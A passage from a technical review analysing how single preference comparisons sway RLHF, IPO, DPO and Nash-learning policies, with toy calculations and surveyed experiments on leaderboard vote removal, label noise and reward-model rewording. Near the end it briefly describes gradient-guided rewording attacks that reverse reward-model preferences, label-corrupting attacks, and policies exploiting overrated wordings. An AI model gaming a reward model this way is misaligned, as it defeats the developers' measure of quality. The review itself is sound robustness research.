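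| Nash | 0.1 | 6 / 37 / 57 | 90 / 9 / 1 |
| Nash | No penalty | 0 / up to 68 / the rest | 100 / 0 / 0 |

At τ = 1, reversing the comparison changes the policy less with IPO than with Bradley-Terry rewards. Response 3's share falls from 48% to 25%, instead of from 100% to 0%. At τ = 0.1, its share under IPO falls from 99% to 1%, almost as large a change as with Bradley-Terry rewards.

After response 1 loses the lone comparison, no method ranks it first. Response 1's share equals the policy's average true reward, because the other two responses have a true reward of 0. Every policy in the third column does worse than the untrained reference policy, which has an average true reward of 0.33.

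The penalised Nash policy at τ = 0.1 is less extreme than the IPO policy because response 3 gains only by beating response 1, and that advantage matters less as response 1 becomes rarer. However, most of the probability that response 3 loses goes to response 2, which is equally bad.

The Nash calculation also had an advantage, because setting the unseen pair to 1/2 amounts to adding an imaginary even record. If every method gets one imaginary win for each side of every pair, the share of response 1 at τ = 0.1 becomes 42% with Bradley-Terry rewards, 46% with IPO and 24% with the penalised Nash policy. Without a penalty, the Nash policy still never gives response 1. Bradley-Terry rewards and IPO do better because they give each response a single score. Response 1 usually beats response 2, so response 3's imaginary loss to response 2 also lowers response 3's score relative to response 1. A tabular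 preference model treats every pair separately, so that loss doesn't change its estimate for responses 1 and 3.

### A cycle of near-ties

In the other dataset, raters compare each pair among three responses 101 times. Response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1, each by 51 to 50. By symmetry, all three rewards are equal, and the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time.

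If one of response 3's wins over response 1 becomes a loss, response 1 beats both of the others by 51 to 50. The unpenalised Nash policy then always gives response 1, so changing one comparison out of 303 has moved two thirds of the probability. Reversing any of the 153 comparisons won by the response that leads its pair also produces a policy that gives only one response, while reversing any of the other 150 produces a 60/20/20 split.

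Collecting more data does not prevent the jump if the leads stay at one comparison, even at 500,001 to 500,000. Munos and colleagues use an example with three types of rater to show that Nash policies change smoothly. In that example, each winning response had about two thirds of the judgements, so no single rater could overturn a majority. The policies change smoothly because of those wide margins, not because of the Nash objective alone.

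The jump lowers the average win rate only slightly. In the original data, a policy that always gives response 1 still wins at least 50 of 101 comparisons against any alternative.

The jump disappears with a KL penalty. The table shows the shares of responses 1, 2 and 3 after the reversal if each started at one third.

| Method | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 38 / 33 / 29 | 52 / 30 / 18 |
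| IPO | 34 / 33 / 32 | 38 / 33 / 29 |
| Nash | 34 / 33 / 32 | 38 / 33 / 29 |

### Why equal τ is not a fair comparison

At τ = 0.1, the IPO and Nash learning policies seem much steadier than the Bradley-Terry policy because their KL penalty is effectively about four times as strong. Near indifference, a reward gap is always about four times the corresponding preference gap, and both are divided by the same τ. Here, the reversal opens a reward gap of 0.0132 between responses 1 and 2, but a gap of only 0.0033 in average win rate. If developers use τ = 0.025 for IPO and Nash learning and τ = 0.1 for Bradley-Terry rewards, all three policies come out at 38/33/29.

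In practice, developers choose different values of τ for the two methods. The summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues used 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for Nash learning. With these values, the reversed comparison would raise response 1 to 42% under Bradley-Terry rewards and to 48% under Nash learning. So Nash learning, which looked steadier at equal τ, would be less steady at these values, at least on these data.

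IPO is still more stable than Bradley-Terry when preferences are lopsided. Suppose one response in a well-sampled pair wins a fraction p of the comparisons, and IPO's τ is a quarter of the Bradley-Terry τ. Reversing one comparison then moves the Bradley-Terry log-ratio about 1/(4p(1 − p)) times as far as the IPO log-ratio. This factor is 1 for an even pair, 2.8 at p = 0.9 and 25 at p = 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

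The tradeoff is that IPO responds less to strong preferences. If the Bradley-Terry policy uses τ and IPO uses τ/4, a 99% preference produces a log-ratio of 4.6/τ under Bradley-Terry and 1.96/τ under IPO. A 99.99% preference produces 9.2/τ and 2.0/τ, respectively. Whether this is a drawback depends on how much developers want the policy to distinguish a very strong preference from an almost unanimous one.

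The 1,000-to-1 dataset is an extreme case of a lopsided pair, so IPO keeps some of its advantage there after the adjustment. Under IPO at τ = 0.25, the policy gives response 3 84% of the time if it wins the single comparison and 9% if it loses. Under Bradley-Terry rewards at τ = 1, those figures are 100% and 0%. The difference is larger with a strong penalty. If response 3 wins, the Bradley-Terry policy at τ = 10 still gives it 100% of the time, while the IPO policy at τ = 2.5 gives it 39% of the time.

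### IPO as least squares

The IPO loss is a sum of squared errors, so in simple models the effect of one comparison has an exact formula. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses policies in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, apart from a normalising constant. This describes a language model when developers train only its last layer. The features are then the inputs to that layer.

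For each comparison, let x be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let θ be the weights. With a uniform reference policy, the log-ratio of winner to loser is x·θ, and IPO minimises

Σ (x·θ − 1/(2τ))².

This is ordinary linear regression with the same target for every data point. If the matrix S has one row x for each comparison, the solution is

θ = (1/(2τ)) · (SᵀS)⁻¹ Sᵀ1,

where 1 is a column of ones.

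Reversing a comparison replaces its row x with −x. The matrix SᵀS is the sum of xxᵀ over all comparisons, so it stays the same, while Sᵀ1 changes by −2x. The log-ratio of the reversed pair therefore falls by exactly ℓ/τ, where

ℓ = xᵀ(SᵀS)⁻¹x.

Statisticians call ℓ the leverage of the data point. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the comparisons add up to the number of independent weights the data determine.

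The influence formula for Bradley-Terry rewards has nearly the same form as the one for IPO, but it weights each comparison by p(1 − p), while IPO weights all comparisons equally, however strongly one response is preferred. Equal weighting solves the problem of near-certain preferences but not the problem of isolated comparisons.

In the 1,000-to-1 dataset, the thousand comparisons share a total leverage of 1, or 0.001 each, while the lone comparison has a leverage of 1. Reversing the lone comparison changes the log-ratio by the full 1/τ, from 0.5/τ to −0.5/τ. If raters judge only one pair of responses for each prompt, every comparison in a tabular model has a leverage of 1. Shared weights reduce the average leverage, which is at most 0.08 with 4,096 weights and 50,000 comparisons. At τ = 0.1, reversing a comparison of average leverage would then change the odds for its own pair by a factor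 of at most about 2.3.

Sharing weights also removes the guarantee that IPO changes the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e^(1/τ). In the earlier example where only length matters, raters prefer the longer response in 600 of 1,000 pairs that differ by one unit. IPO then raises the log-ratio by 0.1/τ per unit of length. For two responses that differ by 100 units, the increase is 10/τ, ten times the tabular limit of 1/τ. Reversing one comparison changes the log-ratio for these two responses by 0.1/τ, compared with 0.42/τ for Bradley-Terry rewards. Most of that difference again comes from the factor of four.

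Ramesh and colleagues use the regression in a way that can make individual comparisons more influential. They want a policy that works for every group of raters, so they give more weight to groups with a higher loss and divide each group's weight by its number of comparisons. If two groups have equal weight but one supplies 10 comparisons and the other 1,000, each comparison from the small group counts 100 times as much. In their test on survey answers from five countries, the method improved results for the worst-served group. Protecting a minority is a reasonable aim, but this weighting makes the policy more sensitive to a mistake in one of the minority's few comparisons.

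### Responses that nobody compared

The regression formula requires an inverse, which doesn't exist when the comparisons leave some weights undetermined. In a tabular model, this happens if raters never compare one of the responses, as Azar and colleagues noted.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove this formally in *The Importance of Online Data*. In their example, the reference policy gives responses 1 and 2 half the time each and never gives response 3. Raters compare only responses drawn from the reference policy. Even with unlimited data, the IPO loss determines only the ratio π(1)/π(2), so a policy that gives response 3 half the time can minimise it. That policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so its value under the objective that IPO was meant to maximise is negative infinity. (The proof gives the log of the ratio as p/τ, where p is the probability that response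 1 beats response 2. It should be (2p − 1)/(2τ), but the argument doesn't depend on this.)

This happens because IPO enforces the KL penalty only through the responses in the dataset. DPO has the same weakness. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail just as badly even if its implicit rewards are almost exactly right for every response the reference policy gives.

Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem when its rewards are bounded, because the model generates new responses during policy optimisation and the KL penalty applies to those too. If every reward lies between −R and R, the KL divergence of the optimal policy is at most 2R/τ. Song and colleagues concede that an infinite reward for response 3 would break RLHF as well, but they consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. Their case for RLHF thus depends on the kind of practical safeguard that defenders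 of ordinary reward training also cite. A regularised reward model can be safer than IPO for a response that nobody compared.

The result shows that bad policies can minimise the loss, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In a tabular model, gradient descent from the reference policy never directly adjusts the score of a response that is missing from the data. In a neural network, training can change that score through weights shared with other responses, and the change can be in the right direction. Song and colleagues give an example with linear features in which DPO correctly raises the probability of the best response even though raters never saw it.

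They also tested a partial fix for DPO that adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses from the model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with three random seeds, the fix lowered the KL divergence of a 2.8-billion-weight model from 69 to 49 and raised its win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. In a smaller model, the KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. They did not test the penalty with IPO, but it doesn't depend on which loss developers use for the comparisons.

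### When users disagree

The strongest theoretical result in favour of Nash learning concerns disagreement among users. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1. A user prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β sets how strongly choices depend on utility. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's policy, for the population of users that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means that the policy can provide as little as half the best achievable average utility.

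With unlimited comparisons, Nash learning has a distortion of

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. If users choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is 2.34. No method can guarantee less for large sets of responses if each user makes only one comparison.

The proof uses the fact that a Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Over the relevant range, the curve σ lies between two lines, one with σ's steepest slope, 1/4, and the other with its average slope from 0 to β. This limits how much lower the Nash policy's average utility can be while it still wins half the time. The limit is the ratio of the two slopes, which is the formula above.

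RLHF and DPO do worse than Nash learning. Without a KL limit, their distortion grows at least in proportion to β, about twice as fast as for Nash learning, and at most in proportion to β². With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons are against a popular response c, which the reference policy almost never gives. A small minority loves response b, while the majority slightly prefers response a to b. Response b wins a few more comparisons against c than a does, so it gets a higher reward. Because the KL limit keeps the policy away from c, the policy favors b, although a has a much higher average utility. If developers sample the two responses in each comparison in a correlated way, the distortion of RLHF is unbounded.

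These results do not extend to every preference-based method. Gölz and colleagues point out that without regularisation, IPO, DPO and RLHF all select the response with the highest average win rate. In that case, IPO has the same weakness as RLHF, and only Nash learning has the better guarantee.

The bounds also don't limit the effect of one comparison. In the 1,000-to-1 dataset, all raters have the same true rewards, so there is no disagreement to handle, but the unpenalised Nash policy still gets no reward. Gölz and colleagues give a version of the bounds for finite data, but its error term includes 1/(nμ²), where n is the number of comparisons and μ is the sampling probability of the rarest response. If μ is about 1/n, as in the hard case that Zhu and colleagues study, this term grows with n and the bounds guarantee nothing.

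### Sampling and repeated training

IPO scores each response by its average win rate against the responses that developers sampled. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) assume that the true win probabilities are known and prove that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that IPO will rank first a response that beats all others. For some sets of preferences, developers could move such a response to any position except last just by changing how often raters see each response.

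For example, suppose response 1 beats responses 2 and 3 with probability 51% each, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 90%. IPO ranks response 1 above response 2 only if response 3 makes up less than 2.5% of the sample. If developers sample the three responses equally, response 2 comes first because it beats response 3 so often.

Such reversals can't happen if preferences grow stronger as responses get further apart in the ranking, as they do under the Bradley-Terry model. IPO then always gets the order right, and sampling changes only the size of the gaps between responses. Chen and colleagues show that sampling good responses more often can widen the gaps between them and make the policy less varied.

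The choice of sample matters more when developers train repeatedly and collect new comparisons from each new policy. Let α measure how closely the reference policy follows the current policy, from 0 if it stays fixed to 1 if developers replace it each round. Let f be the fraction of sampled responses that come from the current policy. For a three-way cycle in which each winner has probability 1/2 + a, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy never settles near equal thirds if

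α² + a²f²/(3τ²) > 1,

unless it starts there exactly. With a fixed reference and all responses from the current policy, a cycle of two-thirds preferences is unstable when τ is below about 0.096. The 51-to-50 cycle becomes unstable only below about 0.003.

With those choices of α and f, if the policy stopped changing, it would be the penalised Nash policy. Calandriello and colleagues had shown that online IPO has this equilibrium, but Chen and colleagues show that fully optimising the policy in each round can fail to reach it. They also prove that the policy does settle when α and f/τ are small enough. Similarly, in their simulations based on Nvidia's HelpSteer ratings, larger values of α or f/τ made the policy fluctuate more on cyclic preferences. They created those cycles by choosing a rating attribute at random for each pair, so the simulations don't show how common cycles are. DPO behaves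 in much the same way in their analysis.

These results concern sampling and feedback between rounds, and they assume exact win probabilities. Repeated training can still amplify a single comparison. Suppose developers apply IPO to the 51-to-50 cycle at τ = 0.1, keep the same comparisons and use each new policy as the next reference. With the original data, the policy stays at equal thirds in every round. If one comparison is reversed, each round adds 0.033 to the log-ratio of response 1 over response 2. Response 1's share rises to 34% after one round, 39% after five and 99% after 140. The growth is slow, but the KL penalty no longer limits it.

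## What experiments on real comparison data show

The most exact experiments on small changes to comparison data rank already trained models rather than training new ones. This is because removing a few votes from a leaderboard and refitting it takes minutes on a laptop, while retraining a language model takes far more computing.

### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users send a prompt to two language models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. The site fits one Bradley-Terry score to each model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* tests how few votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranks first.

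The search starts with the models whose scores are closest, such as those in first and second place, and uses the influence formula to choose which votes to remove. These can include votes that involve neither of the two models being compared. The researchers then refit every score exactly without those votes, which confirms each reported change of rank. The search can still miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the ranking.

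On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) lifted GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, above GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, a user had preferred a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. GPT-5.1, a newer model that the researchers showed the answers to, classified both votes as untypical of what users would prefer. Removing three votes changed the top five.

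GPT-4-1106-preview had appeared in more votes than any other model on the site, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result. The researchers ran the same check on other leaderboards, some judged by humans and some by a language model.

| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
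| Vision Arena | Human | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Human | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Human | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Human | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The problem isn't specific to language models. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA basketball games also changed the top team.

### Why MT-bench was more robust

MT-bench compares six models on 80 questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones. The researchers suggest that these questions and the expert annotators make its rankings more robust. However, MT-bench was also more robust than every other leaderboard in the table when an AI judged the answers, so the experts can't be the whole explanation.

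The researchers also found that a ranking is easier to overturn when the two scores are close, which probably matters more. The top two models on Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4, while the top two on MT-bench were GPT-4 and Claude-v1, models from different developers.

A rough calculation shows how the number of removals needed depends on the gap in scores. If a model has taken part in n votes, and v is the average of p(1 − p) over them, removing one surprising loss raises its score by about 1/(nv). Closing a gap of Δ therefore takes about Δnv removals. As a share of all votes, this depends on the gap and on the share of votes that involve the model, but not on the size of the dataset. Each MT-bench model takes part in about a third of the comparisons, and a typical Chatbot Arena model in less than 5%. Even a tenfold difference in participation would explain little of the almost 800-fold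 difference between 0.003% and 2.7%, so most of it must come from the gap.

### From a ranking to a policy

The same calculation suggests that the change on Chatbot Arena would hardly matter to a regularised policy. If a model has taken part in 5,000 votes and v is 0.2, removing a surprising loss raises its score by about 0.001. Two removals can then overturn a lead of at most 0.002, which corresponds to a 50.05% win rate for the leader. If the policy chose between two responses with these scores, closing that lead would shift their probabilities by at most half a percentage point at τ = 0.1 and 5 points at τ = 0.01. An unregularised policy would switch completely to the other response, but it would lose at most 0.002 of reward, measured by the original scores.

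Leaderboards understate how far a single comparison can move a score in a preference dataset. A leaderboard has a few dozen models, many with thousands of votes, while most responses in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison. Those votes link the models strongly, so a single vote can't produce the large jumps in score that a weak link allows. The Chatbot Arena result shows that small changes can reorder near-ties even in well-connected data, but it doesn't show how often a preference dataset contains a comparison that would move a reward gap by 1 or more.

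### Random changes and chosen changes

The researchers also dropped a random 1% of the votes in each dataset, refitted the scores and repeated this 100 times. On Chatbot Arena with human judges, the top model kept its place in 77% of the trials, even though each trial removed about 575 votes. When they dropped 0.1%, or about 57 votes, it kept its place in 97%. On every other dataset, dropping 1% at random never changed the top model.

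Changing randomly chosen comparisons does less damage because the changes push in both directions and mostly cancel. Suppose response a beats response b in 505 of 1,000 comparisons. Reversing six of a's wins puts b ahead. Reversing 100 comparisons at random puts b ahead only about a third of the time, because nearly half of the reversals turn b's wins into wins for a. The net effect of k random changes grows roughly as the square root of k, while the effect of k changes chosen to push in the same direction grows roughly in proportion to k.

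A random test can also miss the comparison that decides the policy. In the 1,000-to-1 dataset, reversing one comparison at random has a 1 in 1,001 chance of changing that one.

Confidence intervals have a similar limitation, because they usually describe random variation. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking based on the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the votes at random and refits the scores each time. Models whose score ranges overlap can share a rank. This ranking is more cautious, but removing 29 votes (0.05%) still brought another model into the top group.

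### One wrong label in simulated control tasks

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) used learned rewards to train agents on four simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and driving a small car around obstacles. People or an automatic judge compared pairs of trajectories (recordings of an agent's behaviour). The method first scores each trajectory, then identifies which situations and actions account for the score.

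They first fitted the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, using two different algorithms. A single incorrect label often reordered the trajectories dramatically. Most trajectories also scored close to zero while a few scored several orders of magnitude higher, and these outliers dominated the next step of the method. They then switched to least squares, which was less sensitive to individual mistakes.

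Part of the skew may arise because both algorithms normally return e^r instead of r, which turns a lead of 7 into a factor of about 1,100. But taking logarithms leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the exponential scale can't explain the reordering.

Like IPO, the least-squares method gives every clear win the same finite target. Bewley and Lecue treated a win as a 90% preference, which is a gap of 1.28 on their scale. Suppose a trajectory has five wins and one loss against opponents whose scores are fixed at zero. Its least-squares score is 0.85, and reversing any one result changes that score by 0.43. Its Bradley-Terry score is ln 5 ≈ 1.6, which falls to 0.7 if one win becomes a loss and becomes infinite if the only loss becomes a win.

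The observation is an informal remark in an appendix, with no figures for how often or by how much the order changed. In the paper's main experiments, each task had 600 labels from the automatic judge or 620 from 62 people, and between 200 and 1,000 trajectories. With 600 labels and 200 trajectories, each trajectory appears in six comparisons on average. If the discarded trials were similar, the theory of weak links would predict this kind of sensitivity. Bewley and Lecue did not compare agents trained before and after a label changed, so the remark concerns the scores and not the resulting policies.

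### Changing a third of the labels

A much larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the benefit of optimising against a reward model grows with the number of comparisons used to train it. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users and divided each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. A reward model with 70 billion weights supplied the "true" rewards and labelled all 300,000 pairs. The researchers then trained smaller reward models on these labels, with one pass over the data.

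No response appears in more than one pair, so in a tabular fit each wrong label would put the wrong response infinitely far ahead.

In the clean version of the data, the response with the higher true reward always won. In the noisy version, the researchers drew each winner at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They kept the starting weights and the order of the comparisons the same, so only the labels differed.

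The experiments tested each reward model in two ways, neither of which involved training a policy. Both tests used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt. The first used best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The second applied the exact policy formula to the sampled responses.

With clean labels, the highest true reward that best-of-N could reach grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the reward model with 600 million weights, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs of different sizes with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy labels. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, it explained 98.9% with clean labels and 96.3% with noisy labels. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse in every case.

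Aouad and colleagues derive the curve from a simple selection problem. If true rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of m responses lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so the gain can grow no faster than about √(log M). This limit holds whether the labels are clean or noisy.

The argument that noisy data can come close to the limit relies on a design in which raters compare every pair among √(2M) responses, where M is the number of comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, this gives 774 responses with 773 comparisons each, so random errors average out for every response. The experiment had only one comparison per response, so errors could average out only through the weights that all responses share. Its result is therefore good evidence that shared weights and a single pass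 over the data protect against ordinary disagreement between raters, as defenders of regularised reward training claim. The neural experiments by Zhu and colleagues also support this, since overfitting began only after one or two passes.

The evidence is weaker on how much damage the noise does. The curve's constant and slope can differ between clean and noisy labels, so the curve could still fit well even if noise lowered the reward at every dataset size. The curve is also very flat. If noise made 300,000 comparisons only as useful as 30,000 clean ones, the √(log M) term would fall by just 10%. Aouad and colleagues also chose the N that gave the highest true reward for each model, which hides any harm from further optimisation. A developer without access to the true reward could not choose N this way.

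The noise was also mild in that most of the changed labels belonged to pairs whose responses were about equally good. This is because, under the Bradley-Terry model, random labelling reverses a pair with a reward gap of 0.2 about 45% of the time, but a pair with a gap of 4 less than 2% of the time.

The experiment can't rule out a single influential comparison, because it averages reward over 128 prompts. If one altered label lowered a policy's reward by one standard deviation on one prompt, the average would fall by less than 0.01 standard deviations. Even a complete reversal on one prompt would not be noticeable in the average.

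### Retraining after removing comparisons

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained policies after removing some of the comparison data. They used a public dataset of human comparisons of assistant dialogues, with about 120,000 pairs for reward training. They trained a reward model on all the pairs, then removed the pairs to which it gave the smallest reward gaps. They trained a new reward model on the remaining pairs and a new policy against it. As a control, they removed the same number of pairs at random.

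GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the responses human raters preferred in the dataset. The table gives win rates for policies trained on the full data and, for each removal method, on the share of the data that performed best.

| Model and method | All pairs | Random removal | Smallest gaps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, RLHF | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2 7B, RLHF | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
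| Mistral 7B, RLHF | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

For Llama-2 trained with RLHF, random removal did best when it kept only 40% of the pairs, and that result matched the full dataset. Removing the 40% with the smallest gaps raised the win rate by almost ten points. So the choice of pairs mattered more than their number, in line with the leaderboard results. Picking the best share after seeing the win rates inflates the results for both kinds of removal, but it doesn't explain why one did better than the other.

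The pairs with small gaps were unreliable. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge each of 512 training pairs twelve times. It agreed with the original labels less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest.

Removing close pairs may produce better policies on average while making some reward gaps more sensitive to a single comparison. Reward models trained on the filtered data ranked test pairs about as accurately as before, but they predicted the preferred response with more confidence, which means larger reward gaps. At the same τ, larger gaps let the policy move further from the reference, which could account for part of the improvement in win rates. But near-certain preferences constrain reward gaps only weakly in the Bradley-Terry model, so one comparison could change those gaps more. The experiment didn't test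 the effect of a single comparison, because even the 40% removal took out about 48,000 pairs at once.

None of the experiments described here retrained a language-model policy after changing one comparison. Such a test would have to separate the comparison's effect from ordinary variation between training runs, since two runs on identical data can differ if they start from different random weights or process the data in a different order. Fixing both, as Aouad and colleagues do, would help, as would repeating the whole test with several random seeds. Researchers could use the influence formula to choose which comparisons to change.

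### Rewording a response

Reward models can also reverse a preference without any change to the training data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this with four reward models on pairs of responses to harmful requests and factual questions. For each pair that a model ranks correctly, the procedure finds the words in both responses that the reward is most sensitive to. GPT-4o then replaces those words while trying to keep the meaning, and the process repeats until the model prefers the worse response.

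This is a worst-case test guided by gradients, like the search for influential votes. But the weights stay fixed, so it doesn't measure the influence of a training comparison.

The reported results include only pairs for which the rewording succeeded, so they don't show what share of pairs a rewording can reverse. Some rewordings may also change the meaning. In one example, a user describes feeling better when drunk. The original reply calmly suggests that alcohol may be a way of coping with stress, while the new version opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to". Some raters might reasonably like the new version less.

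The study also tests a way to repair the models without retraining them. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. For one model, a small classifier using these features distinguished reworded pairs from the originals with about 95% accuracy, compared with 51% using the raw activity. The classifier may partly be recognising GPT-4o's style, because GPT-4o wrote all the reworded responses.

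A learned correction based on the same features restored the right preference for 21% of that model's reworded pairs about harmful requests and 52% of those about factual questions. It kept the right preference for 94% of the original pairs about harmful requests and 100% of those about factual questions. The correction worked much better when the change was a stock phrase added to the end of each response, such as a warning after the better one. Attackers can also cause reversals by corrupting training labels.

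Sensitivity to wording matters for policies because policy optimisation may find wordings that a reward model overrates. Fixing the training comparisons one at a time would not necessarily remove that weakness.
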